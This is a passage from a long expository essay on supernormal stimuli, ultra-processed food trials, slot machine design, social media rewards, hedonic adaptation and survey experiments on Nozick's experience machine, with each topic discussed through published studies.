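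The evidence for a supernormal effect comes from tests in which gull chicks reacted more to a dummy beak with an exaggerated red spot than to a lifelike dummy. *Fluorescent proteins function as a prey attractant* cites these tests as well as the chicks' preference for red over black, which shows only that they prefer the natural colour. *Begging response of gull chicks to the red spot* found that even natural differences in the size of the spot strongly affected how intensely chicks begged.

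In the early 1980s, the biologists Darryl Gwynne and David Rentz saw a male Australian jewel beetle trying to mate with a discarded brown beer bottle at the roadside. They laid four similar bottles on open ground, and two attracted beetles within half an hour, according to KUNC's *The love that dared not speak its name* (2013). Six males mounted the bottles in all, and none left until the researchers removed them. One held on while ants bit his genitals. Females of this species are larger than males and cannot fly, so a male searches from the air for something large, brown and shiny on the ground, according to National Geographic's *Jewel beetle's misplaced affection has deadly consequences*. The experiment was very small, but it showed a harm that the egg tests did not, because the males were missing chances to mate and the ants could kill them.

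Other animals exploit such responses. *Fluorescent proteins function as a prey attractant* describes a jellyfish whose fluorescent lures drew strong, aggressive approaches from young rockfish. But exaggerated stimuli do not always strengthen a response. In *Supernormal Stimulus Begging Calls of Brood‐Parasitic Nestlings Depress the Parental Care*, researchers played the begging calls of cuckoo chicks to barn swallows, which cuckoos seldom use as hosts. They expected the parents to bring food more often, but the males brought it less often, as did the females in response to some of the calls. Only a test can show whether a stimulus is supernormal, and many popular claims about modern life are made without one.

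### Feeding people ultra-processed food

Food is the human case that researchers have tested best. They usually classify it with the NOVA system, which defines *ultra-processed* foods as industrial products made mostly from cheap extracted ingredients and additives. Hall, Ayuketah and colleagues (2019), in *Ultra-processed diets cause excess calorie intake and weight gain*, had 20 adults live on a hospital ward for four weeks, with two weeks on an ultra-processed diet and two on an unprocessed one, in random order. Each day the participants received about twice the food they needed and could eat as much as they liked. The researchers matched the food offered on the two diets for calories, sugar, fat, fibre and salt.

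People ate 508 more calories a day on the ultra-processed diet than on the other diet. They gained 0.9 kg in two weeks on the ultra-processed diet and lost 0.9 kg on the other. Their ratings of the food's pleasantness differed by only about 5 points out of 100, which was not a significant difference. A sample of 20 could have missed a small difference in enjoyment, but the difference in calories eaten was large. *From scarcity to ultra-processed foods* reports that such foods generally produce a stronger motivation to approach them than less processed foods do, so this may be another case in which "wanting" increases without a matching increase in "liking".

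However, there are simpler explanations. People ate the ultra-processed meals faster, by about 17 calories a minute, perhaps because soft food needs less chewing and fullness takes time. The researchers had matched the two diets' calories per gram partly by dissolving fibre in drinks. Without the drinks, the ultra-processed food had about 85% more calories per gram. The ultra-processed diet also had slightly less protein, which could account for up to half of the extra calories if people eat until they have had enough protein.

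Three later trials also compared the two kinds of diet directly. *Ultraprocessed or minimally processed diets following healthy dietary guidelines* (Dicken, Jassil and colleagues, 2025) reports the longest of these, a British trial. *Interpreting ultraprocessed food trial evidence* (Louie, 2026) and *A Critical Review of the Science on “Highly” Processed Food Intake* (Rutigliani, Balagtas and Mattes, 2026) discuss all four trials.

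| Trial | Participants | Time on each diet | Ultra-processed diet compared with the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States (Hall and colleagues) | 20 | 2 weeks | 508 more calories a day; weight rose instead of falling |
| Japan | 9 men | 1 week | 814 more calories a day; 1.1 kg more weight gained |
| Britain (Dicken and colleagues) | 55 | 8 weeks | Weight fell by 1.05% instead of 2.06% |
| Denmark | 43 men | 3 weeks | No significant difference in calories; weight did not fall, as it did on the other diet |

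The British participants lost weight even on the ultra-processed diet, which followed the government's advice on healthy eating. Plentiful ultra-processed food therefore does not always make people overeat. But ten participants dropped out while on the minimally processed diet and none while on the ultra-processed one, although the researchers delivered all the meals for free. Participants found the minimally processed food less appealing, and it may also have been less convenient.

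*Ultra-processed foods and cardiometabolic risk*, another review from 2026, says that the feeding trials consistently found higher intake and weight on ultra-processed diets. Louie replies that none of the four trials isolates the effect of processing, because the diets differed in many other ways. In the Danish trial, the ultra-processed diet had a quarter of the fibre and twenty times the added sugar of the comparison diet. Rutigliani and colleagues add that Hall's participants ate less of the ultra-processed food as the days went by, and calculate that the difference in intake between the diets would have disappeared within another two weeks. But that calculation extends a straight-line trend from only fourteen days of data, which is a weak basis for predicting the next fourteen, and the difference was still 459 calories a day in the second week.

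Hall's trial had no period on people's usual diets, so its result could also mean that the unprocessed diet lowered energy intake. *Consuming an unprocessed diet reduces energy intake* reanalyses the data with an emphasis on this reading, and credits people with a "nutritional intelligence" that helps them when they eat unprocessed food. People lost as much weight on the unprocessed diet as they gained on the processed one, which fits either reading.

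Keeping the food ultra-processed and changing one property is a better way to find out what makes people overeat. *Eating rate has sustained effects on energy intake from ultraprocessed diets* compared two diets that were both about 95% ultra-processed, one eaten quickly and the other slowly, and found that eating speed affected intake throughout the two weeks. In an 11-day trial, *The sustained effect of texture-based eating rate on food intake*, people who ate less because their food took longer to chew did not make up for it later. In *Short-term effects of high-protein, lower-carbohydrate ultra-processed foods on human energy balance*, 21 adults spent 54 hours on each of two ultra-processed diets and ate about 196 fewer calories a day on the one with more protein, though they still ate more than they burned. "Processing" therefore seems to be a loose name for several properties that manufacturers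 can adjust separately, such as softness, density and protein content.

### Whether "food addiction" is an apt name

In *From tobacco to ultraprocessed food*, Gearhardt, Brownell and Brandt (2026) compare ultra-processed foods to cigarettes. They argue that the makers of both design their products to deliver an optimal dose quickly, use additives to make them more appealing and make them available everywhere. They consider these foods addictive substances that "hijack human biology".

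In *Brain dopamine responses to ultra-processed milkshakes are highly variable*, Darcey, Guo and colleagues (2024) tested a popular argument for this view, that such foods flood the brain with dopamine as drugs do. They used the same kind of scan that Watson's group used on heroin users. Fifty adults fasted overnight, then drank a vanilla milkshake high in fat and sugar. The scans detected no significant rise in dopamine on average, and people with more body fat did not respond differently. Stimulant drugs reduce the tracer's binding by 10 to 20%, so any effect of the milkshake was probably much smaller.

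This result is evidence against a flood of dopamine, but not necessarily against addiction. Nicotine is addictive, yet it reduces binding by only about 5%, and some studies have detected no effect. Darcey and colleagues excluded anyone with disordered eating, who might have responded most. Among the people they scanned, those with a larger response in some parts of the striatum later ate more cookies at a buffet, but the correlations were weak and the researchers had not planned that analysis in advance.

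The other main evidence comes from the Yale Food Addiction Scale, a questionnaire that Ashley Gearhardt and colleagues adapted from the criteria for substance dependence. *Validating CRAVED* cites a meta-analysis in which 14% of the general population and 55% of people with binge eating disorder scored as addicted. Oliveira, Bestetti and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning the validity of food addiction*, think the scale relabels problems that psychologists already recognise, such as binge eating and distress about food. Their strongest example is that some patients with anorexia, who severely restrict what they eat, also score as addicted to food because they feel out of control around it. In a nationally representative survey, underweight people reported more symptoms than any other weight group.

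*Addiction spectrum disorder* notes that neither DSM-5 nor ICD-10, the World Health Organization's older manual, recognises food addiction. *Now is the time to recognize and respond to addiction* calls this a double standard, because DSM-5 lists caffeine use disorder as a condition for further study based on nine studies with small clinical samples. That is a fair argument for more research, but a person can overeat without being addicted, and Hall's trial suggests that most people do when food is calorie-dense, soft and free. The term may fit a minority who crave particular foods, binge on them and repeatedly fail to stop. Addiction is a poor explanation for the extra 500 calories a day that ordinary volunteers ate without reporting more hunger.

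### One spin of a slot machine

A slot machine takes money and, at unpredictable moments, gives some back, without providing any drug or nutrient. Psychologists call this a *variable-ratio schedule*, in which a reward follows a varying number of responses. Animals on such schedules respond quickly and steadily, and they keep going long after the rewards stop because they are used to long runs without one. In the 1950s, B. F. Skinner, who studied these schedules in pigeons and rats, compared them to gambling.

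Random rewards keep producing prediction errors, however long someone plays. Suppose a spin costs $1 and one spin in ten, at random, pays $9. An experienced player expects 90 cents back on average, so a payout produces an error of 9 − 0.9 = +8.1, and any other spin produces an error of −0.9. The girl with the star chart stopped being surprised once she expected her star, but this player can't predict which spins will pay, so every win surprises her.

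But these errors average out to zero. Unlike the drug in Redish's model, the machine should never come to seem worth more than the 90 cents it returns, so the theory does not explain why anyone pays a dollar for it. Uncertainty itself may be attractive. Christopher Fiorillo and colleagues found in 2003 that monkeys' dopamine neurons fired increasingly fast while the animals waited for an uncertain reward, and that this increase was greatest when the odds were even. Animals do not always prefer a gamble, however. In Tedford, Holtz and colleagues' *A new approach to assess gambling-like behavior in laboratory rats* (2014), rats chose between a small burst of brain stimulation that always came and a larger one that came only sometimes. They chose the larger one less often as its odds fell, but the decline was less steep when they were taking a dopamine agonist of the kind that makes some Parkinson's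 patients gamble.

Modern machines also present some losses as wins. Suppose a player bets 1 cent on each of 20 lines, the patterns across the screen that can pay out, for a total of 20 cents. One line wins and pays 5 cents. The player has lost 15 cents, but the machine flashes the winning line, plays a jingle and counts up the 5 cents. If she had bet 1 cent on that line alone, the same payout would have been a real win of 4 cents. Betting on more lines makes payouts more frequent, but many of them are smaller than the total bet.

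Mike Dixon and colleagues at the University of Waterloo in Canada called these outcomes *losses disguised as wins*. In a 2010 experiment, they measured novice players' sweating, a sign of arousal, after each spin. The players reacted to disguised losses much as they did to wins, and more strongly than to ordinary losses. Sweating cannot show whether players thought they had won, so in 2015 the group changed the sounds. With the usual jingles, players tended to remember winning more often than they had. When a disguised loss came with an unpleasant sound, they were much better at recognising it as a loss. The payouts were the same, so the sounds must have helped to mislead them. Short laboratory sessions with novices cannot show whether this makes people gamble away more money over months.

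### Near misses and the machine zone

In a near miss on a slot machine, two cherries line up and the third stops just short. A near miss pays nothing and, on a machine of pure chance, doesn't help predict the next spin. In a 2009 study, Luke Clark and colleagues found that people rated near misses as more unpleasant than other losses but wanted to keep playing more after them. This happened only when the players had chosen the symbol themselves. Near misses also activated parts of the striatum that responded to wins. These results fit Robinson and Berridge's distinction between wanting and liking.

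A near miss can make people want another go for a moment, but it is less clear that it keeps them at the machine. In an experiment that Jason Kassinove and Mitchell Schare published in 2001, students played longer after a period in which 30% of spins were near misses than after one with 15% or 45%. But Jeffrey Pisklak and colleagues reviewed the research in 2020, ran new tests on pigeons and people, and found no good evidence that near misses reinforce gambling.

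The anthropologist Natasha Schüll spent years interviewing gamblers and machine designers in Las Vegas for her book *Addiction by Design* (2012). Many of the heavy gamblers told her they played to stay in what they called the machine zone, rather than to win. In this absorbed state, time, money and other people faded away. A large win even irritated some of them because it interrupted the rhythm. The designers worked to keep people playing longer, with faster games, comfortable seats and fewer reasons to get up.

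Schüll's account makes it harder to say which reward the machine exaggerates. If players mainly want relief from their worries, jingles and near misses matter because they keep the game moving, and Koob's emphasis on escaping distress may explain their gambling better than the promise of money does. Schüll's interviews show that gamblers' winnings and losses can fail to reveal why they play, but she sought out people with serious gambling problems, so the interviews cannot show how common the zone is.

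Gambling disorder is the only behavioural addiction that DSM-5 fully recognises. A diagnosis requires four of nine signs within a year, such as chasing losses, lying about gambling or needing to bet more for the same excitement. In 2024 a *Lancet Public Health* commission estimated that 46% of the world's adults had gambled in the past year and 1.4%, or about 80 million people, had a gambling disorder or problematic gambling. Among adults who used online casinos or slots, the estimate was about 16%. The products may cause some of this difference, but people who already have a problem may seek out the fastest games.

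As with drugs, many problem gamblers stop without help. Wendy Slutske analysed two national US surveys in 2006 and found that more than a third of people who had ever been pathological gamblers reported no symptoms in the past year, although only about one in ten had ever sought treatment. This is one reason to be careful with the word "hijacked", since people stop even though the machines are as well designed as before.

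### Likes and posting

A social media app exploits rewards that people get from one another, such as attention and approval. It delivers them as numbers, at unpredictable times, from far more people than anyone could meet in a day. Unlike a snack or a slot machine, the feed is also tailored to each user by software, based on what has kept their attention before.

Björn Lindström and colleagues asked in 2021 whether people learn from likes as animals learn from food. They analysed more than a million posts by over 4,000 people and fitted a learning model to the time between posts. The model builds on an earlier theory of how fast a rat should press a lever. Acting quickly takes effort, which the theory counts as C/τ, where τ is the time between actions. Waiting means going without rewards that arrive at an average rate R, so it costs R × τ. The total is smallest when:

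τ = √(C/R)

If likes come in four times as fast, the best interval between posts is half as long. People's posting largely followed this pattern, but the posting data alone couldn't show that likes made people post sooner. People might have gained likes by posting more often or because they were having an eventful week. The researchers then ran an online experiment with 176 people in which they controlled the likes, and people posted sooner when they got more.

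So likes reinforce posting. But the same reward-learning theory also describes a healthy rat working for food and a person who answers letters sooner when friends write often. The theory's good fit to posting behavior shows that people learn from social rewards, but it doesn't show that they have lost control over seeking them.

### How common the disorders are, and how long they last

The World Health Organization added gaming disorder to its current manual, ICD-11. To meet the definition, a person must have impaired control over gaming, give it priority over other interests and continue despite harm. The pattern must also seriously affect the person's life and normally last at least a year. DSM-5 lists internet gaming disorder only as a condition for further study, with a threshold of five out of nine signs. Neither manual includes social media addiction.

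Estimates of how many people have a gaming or social media problem depend heavily on where researchers set the threshold. Andrew Przybylski and colleagues surveyed nearly 19,000 people in four countries for a 2017 study and estimated that 0.3 to 1% of the general population might qualify for a diagnosis of internet gaming disorder. In 2021, Cecilia Cheng and colleagues pooled studies of social media addiction from 32 countries and found an average rate of about 5% in studies with strict criteria and about 25% in those that counted moderate problems. This fivefold difference suggests that the questionnaires measure a continuous trait, with no obvious point at which a habit becomes a disorder.

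Problems with games also come and go. Michael Scharkow and colleagues followed about 900 German gamers for two years and reported in 2014 that only around 1% showed signs of problematic use throughout. A single survey is therefore a poor guide to how many people have a lasting disorder, though even a six-month problem can make a student lose a year of school.

The strongest recent evidence of harm concerns young people. A 2025 study in *JAMA* by Yunyu Xiao and colleagues followed more than 4,000 American children from about the age of ten. Over the next few years, nearly a third reported increasingly addictive use of social media, meaning that they found it hard to stop, felt distressed without it or used it to escape their problems. These children were two to three times as likely as those with low addictive use to report suicidal thoughts or behaviour. Total screen time at the start of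 the study did not predict these outcomes, which supports the view that loss of control matters more than hours of use. But the study was observational, and children may turn to their phones because they are already unhappy.

### Critics of the addiction label

Joël Billieux and colleagues warned in 2015 that researchers were treating everyday pleasures as illnesses. Researchers usually assume that an activity is addictive, they wrote, then take the criteria for drug addiction and replace the drug's name with the activity's. This method had already produced studies of addiction to Argentine tango. Someone who thinks about dancing all day, feels low without it and dances more every year will score highly on such criteria, but may simply love dancing.

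Liam Satchell and colleagues tested the method in 2020 by rewording items from well-known social media addiction questionnaires to ask about spending time with friends offline. Under the usual scoring rules, 69% of 807 people were classed as addicted to their friends. The questionnaires count thinking often about something and using it to feel better as symptoms of addiction, but these are also signs of caring about it. This criticism applies less to stricter definitions, such as ICD-11's, which also require serious harm.

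People can also wrongly label themselves as addicted. Ian Anderson and Wendy Wood found in 2025 that 18% of a sample of American adult Instagram users thought they were at least somewhat addicted, but only 2% had symptoms that put them at risk of addiction. In a follow-up experiment, Anderson and Wood prompted some frequent users to think of their use as an addiction, and those users felt less able to control it and blamed themselves more. Anderson and Wood think that most of these users have a habit, which they could change by removing its cues, and that calling it an addiction discourages them from trying.

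## Long-run studies of whether gains in happiness last

People tend to enjoy a new phone or a higher salary most at the beginning. *Hedonic adaptation* is psychologists' term for the drift of happiness back toward its earlier level after a gain or a loss. In 1971 Philip Brickman and Donald Campbell compared it to a treadmill, on which people keep moving without getting anywhere. Later researchers proposed that each person has a *set point*, a level of happiness that depends mainly on genes and personality. Some even argued that trying to become happier is futile.

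If people adapt to ordinary rewards, better food or more likes would make them happier only for a while, and then they would need still more to get the same lift. An electrode or a drug might avoid this limit because it acts on the brain directly. That depends partly on how completely people adapt in ordinary life.

### Lottery winners and accident victims

Brickman, Dan Coates and Ronnie Janoff-Bulman published the best-known evidence in 1978. They interviewed 22 winners of large lottery prizes, 29 people paralysed in accidents, and 22 people in neither group. When asked to rate their own current happiness from 0 to 5, the winners averaged 4.0, the comparison group 3.8 and the accident victims 3.0. The winners also reported less pleasure than the comparison group from everyday activities such as talking with a friend.

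The accident victims in this study were clearly less happy than the comparison group. Association for Psychological Science's *Life's Ups and Downs May Stick* says readers overlooked this difference. In the popular version of the study, neither a fortune nor a terrible injury affects happiness for long. The study also had only 22 lottery winners, so it could easily have missed a real gain in their happiness.

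The larger problem is that Brickman's group interviewed each person only once. In *Reexamining Adaptation and the Set Point Model of Happiness*, Lucas, Clark and colleagues (2003) point out that people with spinal injuries may have been unusually happy and active beforehand, which would mean their happiness had dropped a lot. The accident victims did remember having been happier than the comparison group, but such memories are less reliable than an interview before the accident would have been.

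### Following people through marriage and unemployment

The German Socio-Economic Panel has interviewed the same people every year since 1984. It asks them to rate their satisfaction with life from 0 to 10, so researchers can compare each person's ratings before and after an event.

Lucas and colleagues used the first 15 years of the panel to study 1,761 people who married and stayed married. Two or more years before the wedding, they were already 0.29 points more satisfied than average. Their satisfaction rose by another 0.23 points around the time of the wedding, but from two years afterwards it was back to its earlier level. Surveys may therefore find married people happier than single people partly because happier people are more likely to marry.

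People varied widely around this average. Someone who started with average satisfaction would move from the 45th percentile to the 75th if their long-term change was one standard deviation better than the norm, and to the 23rd if it was one standard deviation worse. The people who reacted most positively to their wedding tended to remain happier years later. Other life events, such as illness or a new job, may explain some of this variation, but the differences are hard to reconcile with a fixed set point for everyone.

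Couples who already live together may enjoy part of the benefit before the wedding, which would make the gain after it look too small. Lucas and Clark (2005) reanalysed the data in *Do People Really Adapt to Marriage?* to account for this and still found no lasting boost. A textbook chapter from Replication Index (2026) objects that adaptation theory cannot explain couples who stay happy for 50 years. But some of those couples may have been happy people to begin with, like many of the Germans who married.

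Clark, Diener and colleagues (2008), in *Lags and Leads in Life Satisfaction*, extended the analysis to 20 years and six events. They found that people adapted completely to five of the events but only a little to unemployment. The table combines their results with those of other studies that followed people over time.

| Event | How far satisfaction returned to its earlier level, on average |
|---|---|
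| Marriage | Fully, within about two years |
| Birth of a child | Fully |
| Layoff | Fully |
| Death of a spouse | Fully or mostly |
| Divorce | Fully in Clark and colleagues' analysis, but only partly in another analysis of the German panel |
| Unemployment | Very little while it lasted, and not fully after people found work |
| Disability | Very little in one analysis, and by 30 to 50% in another |

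"Fully" here means that the researchers could not detect a lasting change. Clark and colleagues had only 123 widowed men in their sample, for example, so they could have missed a small but permanent loss. *Social comparison and segregation reveal well-being traps* (2026) cites evidence of lasting changes after marriage as well as unemployment, so even the result for marriage is open to dispute.

The results for layoff and unemployment probably differ because many people who are laid off soon find another job. Clark and colleagues tracked people only while they remained unemployed. *Unemployment alters the set point for life satisfaction* (2004) found that people who returned to work were still, on average, less satisfied with life than before they lost their jobs.

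People who develop a long-term disability also tend to stay less happy. In two national panel studies, their happiness fell by 0.40 to 1.27 standard deviations and recovered little over the following five to seven years. Oswald and Powdthavee (2007), in *Does Happiness Adapt?*, estimate that people eventually recover 30 to 50% of the loss, depending on how severe the disability is.

No simple rule predicts which events people adapt to. *Buffering Effects of Physical Activity on Negative Life Events–Life Satisfaction Dynamics* (2026) suggests that people usually recover from misfortunes outside their control, while events that depend partly on their own behaviour, such as job loss and divorce, may have longer effects. Disability does not fit this pattern well. A disability or long unemployment causes new difficulties every day, which may matter more than whether the person had any control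 over the event. But marriage also changes daily life, and its average benefit still fades.

### Whether people adapt or use the scale differently

All these studies rely on people using the rating scale in the same way year after year. Suppose a woman rates her life 7 out of 10, then 5 after becoming ill, and 7 again some years later. She may feel as good as she did before the illness, or she may have lowered her standard for a 7.

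*Scale Norming Undermines the Use of Life Satisfaction Scale Data* (2021) calls the second possibility *scale norming* and argues that it makes adaptation look stronger than it is. The paper uses graphs of how people remembered their satisfaction changing over ten years. Of the 1,127 people whose graphs showed enough change to test for adaptation, only 147 (13%) met even a loose definition of having returned to their earlier level. These graphs can also mislead, because people may misremember how they felt years ago. Still, the result is a reason to treat findings of "full adaptation" as upper estimates of how much people adapt.

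*Modeling Heterogeneity in the Long-Term Trajectories of Individuals' Well-Being* (2025) followed New Zealanders for 13 years and found that people who started with high or low well-being mostly stayed that way. This stability doesn't prove that people have a set point. Personality could explain it, but so could circumstances, since many people's income, health and relationships change little in 13 years.

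### Swedish lottery winners ten years later

Lotteries provide better evidence about cause and effect than marriages do, because chance decides who wins. In 2016, Erik Lindqvist, Robert Östling and David Cesarini surveyed 3,334 Swedish lottery players between 5 and 22 years after the draws. Just over 400 had won at least 1.5 million kronor. *A large lottery win makes us more content with life*, from the Swedish Institute for Social Research, reports that these winners were more satisfied with their lives than people who had won little or nothing, and that the difference lasted more than ten years.

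The winners were much more satisfied with their finances, but no more satisfied with their health or relationships. Most still had a large part of the money, which they could keep using to avoid work they disliked or to stop worrying about bills, and many had reduced their working hours. The study therefore does not show that the thrill of winning lasts.

The winners also rated themselves slightly happier, but the difference was not statistically significant. Lindqvist thinks people answer questions about happiness based on how they feel at the moment, and questions about satisfaction based on what they think they can expect from life. Luhmann, Hofmann and colleagues pooled 188 publications in *Subjective well-being and adaptation to life events* (2012) and found that most events affect judgements of satisfaction more strongly and consistently than they affect feelings. People usually imagine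 wireheading as a way to improve feelings, and the lottery study found no clear gain in those.

### How adaptation could help an animal learn

Adaptation seems like a design flaw if the purpose of pleasure is to make life pleasant. Dubey, Griffiths and Dayan (2022), in *The pursuit of happiness*, asked whether it could instead help an animal find food. They simulated agents that learn from this reward signal:

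f = w₁r + w₂(r − Q) + w₃(r − ρ)

Here r is the objective reward, which is 1 when the agent is at the food and 0 in most other places. Q is the value the agent has learned to expect from its action, and ρ is an aspiration level that the researchers set. The weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ determine how much the agent learns from the objective reward itself, from comparing it with Q, and from comparing it with ρ.

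In one simulation, the agent lived for 5,000 steps on a grid of 49 squares. It could stay at the food and collect a reward of 1 at every step, but the food moved to a different corner every 1,250 steps. The researchers searched for the best settings for each type of agent. The best agent that learned only from the two comparisons collected an average of 2,846, compared with 840 for the best one that learned only from the objective reward.

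A simpler version with four squares shows why. Future rewards are discounted by 0.99 per step, so an agent that learns from the objective reward eventually values the food square at 1/(1 − 0.99), or 100. An agent that compares each reward with an aspiration of 0.95 receives a signal of only 0.05 at the food, and values the square at 5. Suppose the food then disappears, and each agent stays there at first and fully corrects its estimate at every step. The first agent's estimate falls by 1% a step and is still about 60 after 50 steps. The second agent receives −0.95 at each step, so its estimate is below zero by the sixth, and it leaves to look for food while the first agent stays.

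Dubey and colleagues use the reward signal as a rough measure of an agent's happiness, and by that measure the second agent also gets only a twentieth as much happiness from the same food. The most successful agents were moderately unhappy. Agents with aspirations that were too high did badly because everywhere seemed terrible to them. An agent with an aspiration of −0.1 would be content on an empty square, so it would probably never find the food.

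Lowering an agent's aspiration by 0.1 has the same effect as adding 0.1 to every reward if the agent learns only by comparing rewards with its aspiration. An implant that made every moment slightly more rewarding could therefore give such an agent less reason to look for anything better.

The simulation shows that adaptation can be useful to a simple learner, but not that it evolved for this reason. The agent that learned from the objective reward explored mostly by moving at random, so a better way of exploring might have narrowed the gap. Dubey and colleagues acknowledge that their measure of happiness does not distinguish the pleasure of a reward from how strongly it motivates behaviour.

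### Whether drugs and electrodes escape adaptation

Some adaptation begins in the senses. People soon stop noticing the smell of their own home, for example. An electrode in the brain bypasses the senses, so the pleasure it causes might last longer, but the brain can adapt too. Drugs also bypass the senses, and users often develop tolerance to their pleasant effects, as Solomon and Corbit's opponent-process theory predicts.

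Brain stimulation might be an exception. Rats with electrodes at some brain sites press a lever for hours without becoming satiated, Heath's patient with narcolepsy used his stimulator for 17 weeks, and the woman with the pain implant used hers compulsively for two years. Such persistence would be unexpected for most rewards. *Habituation of reinforcer effectiveness* (2014) argues that rewards can lose some of their power to reinforce behaviour when an animal receives them repeatedly. These losses often wear off after a break, so experiments with short daily sessions may miss them.

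Persistent use also does not show that the pleasure lasts. The woman with the pain implant tampered with it to get a stronger current, perhaps because the original current no longer had the same effect. Or she may have wanted more for reasons other than pleasure, since her use came with anxiety.

Researchers could test this directly by keeping the current constant for months, secretly switching the device off at times, and asking people several times a day how they felt. No such study of pleasure seems to exist, and few doctors would implant electrodes in healthy people to run one. The man in Tübingen asked for a higher voltage after one day at 3 volts, which is too soon to tell whether he had adapted.

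The closest long-term evidence comes from deep brain stimulation for depression. Results have been mixed, but some patients' improvements have lasted. Even if stimulation reliably treated depression, that would show only that it can raise people to a normal mood. Keeping someone far above normal may be much harder.

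## Surveys on whether people would enter an experience machine

People might not want a device that could keep them far happier than normal for the rest of their lives. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a machine that could give people any experience they liked. Users would float in a tank with electrodes attached to their brains, feeling as if they were writing a great novel or making a friend. Everyone could plug in, so nobody would have to stay outside to look after others. Nozick asked his readers whether they would plug in, and expected most to refuse.

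According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*, users in Nozick's first version of the thought experiment plug in for two years at a time. In his 1989 version, they stay in for life, forget that they chose to enter, and get their machines from friendly beings from another galaxy.

### The argument against hedonism

Nozick's target was *hedonism about well-being*, the theory that only pleasure and pain make a person's life better or worse for that person. The usual argument has four steps, and Weijers and Nicholls (2018), in *Freebie Problem*, give the second and third in much this form:

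1. If hedonism is true, life in the machine is better for a person than an ordinary life, because it contains more pleasure.
2. Most reasonable people would still choose the ordinary life, even when told to ignore their duties to others.
3. The best explanation is that contact with reality matters to them for its own sake.
4. The best explanation of that, in turn, is that contact with reality is good for them in itself, so hedonism is false.

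Some philosophers have inferred the fourth step directly from the second, but it doesn't follow. Most people value money, for example, but that doesn't mean everyone should.

Nozick thought people refuse partly because someone in the tank never does anything, and so is neither brave nor kind. The University of Notre Dame's *The Experience Machine* quotes him as calling such a person an "indeterminate blob". Nozick also thought people want contact with a world deeper than anything humans could build.

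### How many people refuse

Philosophers mostly agree with Nozick. In all, 1,785 English-speaking philosophers answered Bourget and Chalmers' *The 2020 PhilPapers Survey*. Of the 1,642 who answered the question about the experience machine, 13% would enter or leaned that way, 77% would not, and the rest gave some other answer, according to PhilPapers' *Survey Results*. In PhilPapers' *Editors' thoughts*, the organisers wonder whether they should instead have asked what it is rational to do.

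Students also tend to refuse to enter the machine. For *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!* (2014), Dan Weijers gave each student in first-year marketing and philosophy classes one of seven versions of the question. Of the 79 who read Nozick's version, 66 (84%) preferred reality. Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven found in 2018 that 71% refused when given a shorter version.

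*Experience Machine Experiments* (Weijers, 2018) found a smaller majority against entering the machine in an online survey of 140 American adults. In the scenario, they had already tried the machine, enjoyed it far more than ordinary life and not noticed that it was a machine. Weijers told them to assume that it always worked and to ignore the effects on other people. Asked what was best for themselves, 58% said they should turn it down. Refusal is still the most common answer, but the percentage can vary so much with the wording and the sample that it can't be a simple measure of how much people value reality.

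### People told they are already in the machine

In 2010, Felipe De Brigard reversed the question by asking whether people already in an experience machine would leave. According to The Chronicle of Higher Education, he asked undergraduates who had never studied philosophy to imagine a stranger coming to their door, apologising for a mix-up, explaining that their whole life so far had been a computer program, and offering to unplug them. The versions differed in what the students would find outside the program, and 24 students received each one.

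| What the students learned about their real life | Share who wanted to leave the machine |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 54% |
| They were in a maximum-security prison | 13% |
| They were a multimillionaire artist in Monaco | 50% |

The Monaco version is the most revealing because the life outside was real and sounded luxurious. Hedonists and people who value reality both had a reason to leave, yet half the students stayed. De Brigard attributes this to *status quo bias*, an irrational preference for keeping things as they are. Weijers (2013), in *Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments*, describes independent evidence for the bias from experiments in which students received either a mug or a chocolate bar at random, and only about 10% accepted an offer to swap.

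But attachment to one's present life cannot be the whole explanation. If it were, about as many students would have stayed in the machine as refuse to enter it, whereas if only reality mattered, nearly all would have left. Of the 24 students who knew nothing about life outside, 46% chose to stay, which suggests that both matter. With so few students, though, the true share wanting to leave could plausibly be anywhere from about a third to nearly three quarters. De Brigard also never asked a group Nozick's original question, so any comparison has to rely on students in other researchers' studies.

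The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives only the 13% figure and presents it as the result of reversing the question. This is misleading because those students were choosing between the machine and prison.

Basil Smith objected in 2011 that leaving the machine would also mean losing everyone one knew. He surveyed a broader group in two countries, emphasising that people who left would have to start their lives again, and 71% preferred to stay. In a similar scenario of De Brigard's, 59% preferred to stay. Someone who stays for a husband or a friend, even a simulated one, is not obviously irrational, so "bias" may be the wrong word for part of this effect.

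### Separating the reasons for refusing

People might refuse to enter the machine because they value reality, are attached to the life they have, distrust the machine, feel responsible for others, or have not imagined the offer as described. Researchers have varied the question to tell these reasons apart. *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine* (Rowland, 2017) tests most directly whether reality matters, by making the machine no more enjoyable than ordinary life.

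| Study | Change to the question | Effect on the share choosing the machine |
|---|---|---|
| Weijers (2014) | New wording meant to remove distractions from Nozick's version | Up 16 points |
| | The offer is made to a stranger | Up a further 12 points |
| | The stranger has already spent half his life in a machine | Up a further 12 points, to 55% |
| Weijers (2018) | Family and friends have all entered machines of their own | Up from 42% to 68% |
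| Rowland | The stranger would be equally happy in either life | 10%, compared with Weijers's 55% |

Weijers asked the students for their reasons. About a third of those who refused Nozick's offer gave reasons that the scenario had ruled out, such as a worry that the machine would break down. Another 10% found it scary or unnatural, which Weijers also counted as a failure to imagine the case properly. That seems unfair, since the machine's artificiality was one of Nozick's own reasons for refusing. Some 9% thought coming out every two years would be depressing, a reason a hedonist could give.

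Philosophers did no better when Guido Löhr compared them with other people on several versions of the question. He found such failures in the answers of 46% of the philosophers who chose reality and 39% of the others. The philosophers were only slightly more consistent from one version to the next. In 2016 the philosopher Ben Bramble argued that the machine could not supply the pleasures of love and friendship because computers were too poor at language and facial expressions, although Nozick had stipulated that it could.

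People don't always know why they made a choice, so their stated reasons are weak evidence. The 16-point rise listed for Weijers in the table is better evidence that distractions matter, because it doesn't depend on anyone's explanation. But he changed several things at once, so his results can't show how much of the rise came from distrust.

People may refuse to enter the machine because they feel responsible for others. Some students in Weijers's survey gave this reason even though Nozick told readers that nobody outside would need them, and one philosopher in Löhr's survey objected that his girlfriend would be sad. Asking people to choose for a stranger should weaken this motive, but it may also make them more willing to take risks, because someone else has to live with the result.

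*Attachment to one's present life.* In the version where the largest share chose the machine in 2014, a man named Boris has unknowingly spent half his life in a machine and half in reality, so neither is his status quo. An earlier survey with slightly different wording found the same gap of about 12 points when Boris had this history. But Boris also had nearly all his best experiences in the machine, so respondents may have chosen it for him because his real life sounded dreary.

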